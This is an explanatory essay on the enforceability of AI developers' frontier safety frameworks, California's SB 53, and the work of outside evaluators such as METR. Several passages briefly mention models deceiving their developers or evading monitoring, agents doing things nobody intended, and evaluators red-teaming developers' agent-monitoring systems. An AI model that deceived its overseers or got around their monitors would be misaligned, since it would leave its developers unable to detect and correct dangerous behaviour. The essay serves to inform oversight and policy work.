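# Whether AI developers' published risk frameworks can be enforced, and what outside evaluators such as METR contribute

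## What the frameworks are and who the evaluators are

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. The developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and says what it will do if a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers write their own frameworks and, for the most part, also decide whether they have followed them.

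A few outside organisations, known as evaluators, test the models or examine the developers' safety practices. METR, a nonprofit whose staff developed much of the idea behind the frameworks, has the closest ties to them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the twelve frameworks then in existence. The frameworks most often covered the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some also covered models that copy themselves across servers or deceive the people who train them.

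### One threshold, from capability to decision

Nine of those twelve frameworks contain thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer says it will take further measures. One of the simplest is the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, such a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.

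Anthropic does not fix the test in advance. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. In practice its testers have put together several kinds of evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, METR lists trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a score on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. All of these are proxies. Nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so somebody has to argue from the proxies to the threshold, and the argument can fail. A test of facts about pathogens, for example, may only pick up general knowledge of microbiology, a problem that the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) raises. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest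 developers.)

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to keep a capable model from causing harm, including security, monitoring and limits on use. For this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a package it calls ASL-3 protections, after the "AI Safety Levels" in its earlier policies. The package includes classifiers (automated filters that screen conversations for dangerous content) and controls on which trusted users can be exempt from them. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's restrictions, and protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

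Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose part of the board. Those two bodies must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

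Other developers set slightly different thresholds. In the version that METR compared, OpenAI set its "High" biological threshold at meaningful help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's wording for known weapons has no baseline year. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's, even if both companies interpret their own documents correctly.

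The public learns about this mainly from two kinds of document. A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, describing its tests and safeguards. A risk report is the developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose at a given date. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover unreleased models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This matters because of internal use, which is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations. A model with wide access inside the company could tamper with its successor's training long before customers can use the model, so a system card published at release would come too late.

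### From voluntary policy to legal requirement

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. In that version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. A week later, the group that became METR described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which recommends that a developer say what level of capability its present protections can handle, how it will notice when a model exceeds that level, and whether it is prepared to stop until the protections catch up. The developer should also let outsiders check that it is doing so. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier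 AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of them already had detailed ones. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty as having published by December 2025. IBM and Samsung had put out documents that METR did not count, and the other six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had produced nothing. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty for failing to publish.

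Legislators have since drawn on these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, and GovAI counts New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on the voluntary documents. METR, which proposed the frameworks, had wanted legal requirements of this kind from the start, or at least within weeks. In a passage it revised in October 2023 after criticism from readers, METR said it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

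### METR and the other evaluators

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a project that Beth Barnes led inside the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's research nonprofit. Barnes had earlier worked at OpenAI, where she helped develop safety targets and tested ways of supervising models, according to METR's staff profile *Beth Barnes*. METR's *Updates* dates the plan to leave the Center to 19 September 2023, the same day as Anthropic's first policy, and the separation and new name to 4 December. Barnes is chief executive and Chris Painter is president. METR also has about two dozen technical staff and smaller teams for operations and policy. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

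METR describes its purpose as finding out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are "on track to lose control of them". An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step computer tasks by itself. METR's best-known measurement is the length of the tasks that agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Why donate?*, this length doubled about every seven months over six years. In its January 2026 update, METR found faster growth since 2024. More recently, its staff have studied whether agents might do things that no human intended, and whether the developer would catch them. In March 2026, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research reported on the same exercise at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers discovered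 several new vulnerabilities each time.

METR can do much of this only if the developer agrees. Its list of model evaluations has fifteen entries, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR lists twelve as partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic, and three as done without the company. Those three all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. To test an unreleased model that the developer keeps on its own servers, an outsider needs the developer's permission.

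The Frontier Model Forum calls this field "relatively nascent", and it has few other important organisations. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models scheme, which means deceiving their developers in pursuit of some other goal. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, measures how far models can help with dangerous work in biology. Redwood Research studies how a developer could stay safe even if its own model were working against it. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools that search models for behaviour their developers did not expect. The British government's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers and tests models from the leading developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

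### What an outside check can find out

People often call any outside evaluation an audit, but METR has objected to the word. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, done under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. OpenAI did not give METR the final version of GPT-4 or let it fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what it could be made to do. Nobody had formally committed to considering the results before release. Calling this work an audit would wrongly suggest that someone outside OpenAI had approved GPT-4.

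Outside evaluators try to answer different questions. A model test examines what a model can do, or how it behaves under certain conditions. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was a model test. Finding a model harmless doesn't establish that its developer is following its own framework.

An evaluator reviewing a risk report starts from the developer's argument and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Some reviewers rerun the developer's tests or check their design, but the Frontier Model Forum treats examining the whole chain of reasoning as a separate job, and it is the one closest to the release decision.

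A compliance review checks whether a developer did what its framework says. Anthropic plans to commission one from a third party roughly every year, and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can check whether a risk report appeared on time and went to the board, but does not assess whether the report's judgements were sound. A company could therefore make poor decisions by the correct procedure and still pass every year.

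An audit, in the strict sense, is an outside examination that ends in a formal conclusion about whether a developer's claims or conduct meet a stated standard. A compliance review can count as an audit if the reviewer uses the framework as the standard and reaches such a conclusion. Auditing whether a model is safe is much harder because there is no agreed standard. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities are lacking, and it left auditing out of its report.

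In an embedded assessment, evaluators have access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of its own employees. They can ask what is going on inside the company, including about matters the developer didn't think to put in a report or preferred to leave out. In the main example, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without Anthropic's prior approval, but Anthropic keeps a limited redaction right, meaning a contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. This right covers such things as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how the models are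 built.

### What enforcement requires

Enforcing a framework means making the developer follow it or penalizing the developer for not doing so. This requires a commitment specific enough that one can tell whether the developer has broken it, someone able to detect a breach, someone entitled to judge that it is one, and a consequence the developer cannot waive. The people who detect and judge a breach may be different, since an evaluator who sees a problem may have no authority to rule on it.

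A minor episode from Anthropic's first year under its policy is a good test of these requirements. The company had committed to evaluating its models every three months, and it finished one round three days late. The commitment was definite enough that anyone with the dates could check it. But the account comes from Anthropic's own page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's staff found the delay in an internal review, and the company judged that it posed minimal risk. In response, Anthropic extended the interval to six months in a new version of the policy, on the grounds that rushing makes the tests worse.

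The three-day lapse probably did no harm, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it, but Anthropic would also have been responsible for reviewing and reporting a serious breach. The same review found a less visible fault. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. A tester who leaves these out may conclude that a model is below a threshold when it is above it. To find this fault, an outsider would have needed access to the records of how Anthropic ran the tests.

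Evaluators such as METR can supply that kind of detection if the developer lets them in. They cannot fine a company or stop a release, so only a regulator or a court can impose a binding judgement and a penalty. Bad publicity also harms a developer in a way it cannot waive, though nobody can say beforehand how large the harm will be. The developer controls the commitment for as long as it writes the framework and can rewrite it.

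## What the frameworks promise and how developers can change them

A developer can break only the promises it has made, and many statements in these frameworks are weaker than promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself at each threshold alongside what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations.

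| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
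| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its risk reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| Automated research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and publish the findings | Protection against the most capable states and against insiders, up to the chief executive |

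RAND is an American research institute, and Level 4 on its scale would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers.

For known weapons and for misaligned AI, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk, which could still leave the risk high if the industry were doing badly. Once a misaligned model could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results, Anthropic promises only to describe the situation in its risk reports, so it could publish an alarming report and carry on without breaking that promise.

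Some of the thresholds are more exact. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. It explains in footnotes that there might be hundreds of such specialists, that the team might have millions of dollars, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With these definitions, two honest assessors would be answering the same question, though they could still disagree about whether a model had replaced a specialist.

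### How the twelve frameworks compare

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. They follow practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company using the method states how much risk it will accept, picks measurable signs of danger, and ties each one to a measurable standard for its safeguards. The graders made 780 judgements, one for each company on each criterion, and recorded a score, the passages behind it and their reasons for each.

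Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The graders looked for written commitments and did not measure how good those commitments were or whether the company kept them, so a low score does not show that a company is dangerous. They used a demanding template that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had helped to write. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

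A company would score 54% if it adopted, for every criterion, the best commitment that any of the twelve companies had already made. It could reach that score largely by copying its competitors, without waiting for better science. The gap between the best and median scores was widest in governance, where the best was 75% and the median 20%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, while Cohere, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 mentioned something similar. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI earned no credit on this point. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

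Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies can use these documents to improve their own risk management, but that outsiders can do little with them to hold a company to account. The individual scores are out of date because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both issued new editions, and Anthropic's 34% was for a policy it has since completely rewritten.

### Outside evaluation, "as appropriate"

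The promises about outside evaluators, for example, leave developers discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of them. Anthropic provides for outside parties to evaluate its models "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase in the 2026 edition of its framework. OpenAI, in the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible".

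If OpenAI released a model that no outsider had tested, a critic alleging a breach would have to show that an evaluator was available and that testing was feasible. But OpenAI sets the release date and decides who gets access and how early, so it could make a proper test infeasible by, for example, giving evaluators only four days before launch. "As appropriate" is looser still, because it includes no condition that a critic could check. A developer could satisfy it with one short test by one outside group, or with no test at all if it judged none appropriate. Some allowance is reasonable, since there are few competent evaluators and they may be busy, but these phrases allow far more than that.

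Anthropic makes a firmer promise about its risk reports. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version is significantly redacted, meaning that it leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It declared the threshold met in November 2026 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026), five days after METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that models from July had already crossed it.

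When both conditions hold, the reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it, with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review whether or not the conditions hold, although that review may be private. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewer. This is probably the strongest clause on outside evaluation in Anthropic's policy, because it lets someone other than management demand a review.

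Anthropic has gone further in practice than its written policy requires. METR's staff now work inside the company, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as a voluntary and unilateral commitment. He adds that the company hopes to formalize its recent voluntary steps over time. Version 3.4 of the policy predates the arrangement and does not promise it, so Anthropic could end it without amending the policy.

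### Who can change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The Trust chooses part of the board but has no veto over the wording. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a change and rely on it the same day. Between amendments, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means.

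Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes added outside scrutiny, such as the Trust's new powers in April. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a risk report, but it also reduces the number of people who must receive the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. Anthropic also reworded the automated research threshold in both April and July.

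An earlier amendment came in May 2025, the month Anthropic first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, where previously it had excluded only insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. This may well be right, but Anthropic wrote the standard and then removed a part it found unnecessary just when it had to comply.

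OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under the April 2025 edition of its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Neither company needs the agreement of anyone outside its corporate structure to change its framework.

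Publishing changes to a framework helps outsiders judge them. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell sensible revisions from backsliding when a company keeps no log of its changes. Anthropic keeps such a log, and California law now requires large developers to explain material changes to the frameworks it mandates.

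Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, considers the compliance framework weaker and objects that it contains nothing binding on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a list that includes this complaint, along with Amodei's reply. If Calvin is right, some of Anthropic's best-known commitments may be among the easiest for it to drop.

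### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is the company's largest amendment so far. Before that, the company had described its policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The detailed rules in version 2.2 matched this description, allowing Anthropic to deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place.

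The old pledge to pause had an exception in a footnote, which GovAI traces through the earlier versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and would then put significant effort into persuading the American government to act. The pledge now depended on what other companies did, although many readers took it as unconditional and Anthropic did not correct them.

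In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that explicitly depend on competitors. It will delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make the same strong argument. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before continuing.

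Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. People worried about this kind of race when they first proposed these frameworks. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to its own judgement.

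Anthropic also made several less famous changes:

- Security at RAND's Level 4 became a recommendation for the industry.
- Radiological and nuclear risks disappeared from the policy, as did its references to cyber operations. GovAI notes that the new text gives no reason.
- Anthropic stopped promising an "affirmative case", a positive argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, for any model able to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

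The last change came at an awkward time, because it removed an obligation that was close to applying. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below that level, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to establish and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It removed the level two weeks later. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so it was not hiding the problem.

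One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to do that.

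The other two reasons are that American politics had turned against regulation and that no company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND describes its Level 5, meant to stop the most capable states, as currently impossible. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The old policy also gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive upgrade or a pause.

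GovAI's researchers at first disliked the change but now favor it on balance. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and that risk reports covering internal models give the public new information. They worry that if Anthropic admits to high risk in a report and defends going ahead, it probably won't face the scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, that breaking a pledge to pause would have brought. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. GovAI also argues that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. Calvin objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to stop when it cannot show that the risks are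 under control.

The new text is a worse means of enforcement than the old pledge, even though GovAI is probably right that the old pledge would not have stopped Anthropic in a close race. An outsider could have pointed to a model that lacked a required safeguard and to the sentence forbidding this, and Anthropic would then have had to invoke its exception in public. The new text lets Anthropic go ahead in the same situation without breaking a commitment or invoking an exception.

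### When a competitor lowers its standards

In the April 2025 edition of its framework, the one Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

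These conditions are better than the ones in Anthropic's old footnote, as GovAI describes it. The public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders see that OpenAI had used the clause. The condition about overall risk is a weaker restraint than it looks. Once a competitor has released a dangerous model with weak filters, anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use that one. The extra harm from relaxing OpenAI's filters will then seem small, and every other developer can make the same argument. Each could stay slightly stricter than the least careful company while the standard fell across the industry. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility about all frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

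OpenAI itself also decides whether the other system is high-risk and whether the safeguards are comparable, though it may know little about how a competitor protects its models. An outside reviewer could check that reasoning before the adjustment took effect, but the conditions do not require this.

### Whether the wording should be flexible

There are good reasons to leave developers some discretion. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and note that most existing standards for AI risk predate general-purpose models. A company that writes a precise rule under these conditions may get it wrong.

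In 2023, Anthropic made a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later, it concluded that such abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not call for those safeguards. The 2023 rules also required Anthropic's tests to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In one area, its evaluators never designed the tests to establish that margin, because their methods could not make confident predictions of this kind. Strictly enforcing these rules would have taken effort and probably made nobody safer.

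Flexible wording is a problem because the developer interprets it and benefits from a lenient interpretation. Vague rules also prevent outsiders from judging a plan before the danger arrives, when their judgement would be most useful. A person can criticise this vagueness and still accept that the science is unsettled. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, for example, is an author of both the study that marks companies down for vagueness and the paper on how unsettled the science is.

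Developers could fix much of the vagueness, however, without waiting for better science. Researchers may not know which test shows that a model can help build a weapon, but a company knows whether it can give evaluators three weeks with a model before release, and it can say who must sign the decision. A developer that writes "when available and feasible" could already replace the phrase with a number of weeks. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Commitments like these would still apply if the evidence about biology or autonomy changed, and an outsider could check them using dates and a few documents.

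## State laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has made it illegal for a large AI developer to break its own framework. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter one, SB 1047. SB 53 lets developers choose most of the promises in their frameworks and penalises them for breaking those promises.

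### Who must do what

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers need a framework. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

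| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluation |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
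| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk | Also about whether it follows its framework |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff concerns | No | Yes |
| Pay a civil penalty under section 22757.15 | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller developer must report a serious incident, but the section that sets the penalty applies only to large developers. The state would have to use another law to fine a smaller developer that failed to report one.

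All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. The definition seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model throughout, although that is one of the dangers people most often worry about.

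### What the framework must contain

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. Five were already common in voluntary frameworks: thresholds, safeguards that depend on test results, security for unreleased model weights, the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and internal governance. The developer must also explain how it draws on national and international standards, how it reviews its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company, how it responds to safety incidents, and when it updates the framework. The tenth is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

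A developer that left internal use out of its framework would violate the statute by failing to publish a compliant document. But the statute requires only a description of the developer's approach. It does not specify how low the risk must be, which tests to run, or when to stop. So if Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal use, as Calvin objects, it may be weak but still legal.

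SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", so it also matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic would presumably argue that only its Frontier Compliance Framework does. The Attorney General could reply that the statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits the definition. If Anthropic's reading is right, a company can put its more ambitious promises in a separate document to which the penalty does not apply.

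Under the statute, a developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic's own same-day rule is stricter. A developer could apparently relax a safeguard, release a model under the relaxed rule, and tell the public almost a month later. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for an adequate justification. But because the justification must be published, journalists and rivals can judge whether it makes sense.

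### What developers must tell the public and the state

Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It must also state the extent to which it involved outside evaluators, and it can lawfully say that it involved none. It does not have to name the evaluators, say how long they had with the model, or publish what they found. But it cannot claim more outside testing than it had, because that would be a false statement.

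The ban on false statements has two parts. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is implementing and complying with its framework. The first part applies regardless of which document a statement appears in, so it could cover a claim about the Responsible Scaling Policy even if the policy is not Anthropic's legal framework. A company therefore risks violating the ban if it says anywhere that its models have protections they lack. If it promises protections for next year and then changes its mind, it has probably not lied, unless it never meant to keep the promise.

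An exception applies to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so an executive who sincerely believed something that a quick check would have disproved might not qualify. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework by honest mistake has still broken it, although a court could consider the mistake when deciding how severe the violation was.

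Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the Attorney General later suspects that a redaction hid a breach.

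A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
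- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of the four apply only after someone has been harmed. The last can warn the state earlier, but only if the developer notices the deception and concedes that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

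### The penalty, and whether it rewards vague promises

Section 22757.15 lists four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A customer, competitor or evaluator with proof of a breach can give it to the Attorney General but cannot sue under this section. The section does not specify how to count violations, so releasing one model without a promised safeguard might count as a single violation or as one for each day the model is on sale. That could determine whether the fine is large enough to matter to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

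One criticism of this design is that it encourages developers to make vague promises, because specific ones are easier to break. If two developers each give outside evaluators four days with a new model, the one that promised three weeks has violated SB 53, while the one that promised access "when feasible" probably hasn't.

The ten required topics prevent a company from complying with a framework that omits a topic, such as one with no thresholds. They do little to prevent vagueness about how high the thresholds are or what the developer will do when a model crosses one. The duty to justify changes works a little better, because a company that replaces "three weeks" with "when feasible" has to announce and defend the change. That duty does not help if the developer was vague from the beginning, and the low SaferAI scores suggest that most were.

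A possible $1 million penalty probably gives a company little reason to make its framework vague, and little reason to comply with it if the fine is all the company fears. A much larger penalty would deter breaches better, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to avoid specific commitments, unless the law required them to be more specific.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken California's AI safety law came within six weeks of the law taking effect, and it depended on the meaning of an unclear sentence. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first OpenAI model classified as "High" risk for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research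 or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

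The Midas Project disputed the facts as well as OpenAI's reading of the requirement. It pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI could not prove that the new model lacked the ability. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Calvin read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI has a larger stake in the question than Calvin, but he has one too, since an analysis by the California Legislature lists his organization, Encode, among SB 53's three sponsors.

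A court would first have to decide what the sentence means. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would then have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and would want evidence from someone other than OpenAI. Outside evaluators who measure the length of tasks an agent can complete could provide some. OpenAI's sincerity would help it against a charge of making a false statement, but the statute gives no good-faith defence for failing to comply with a framework.

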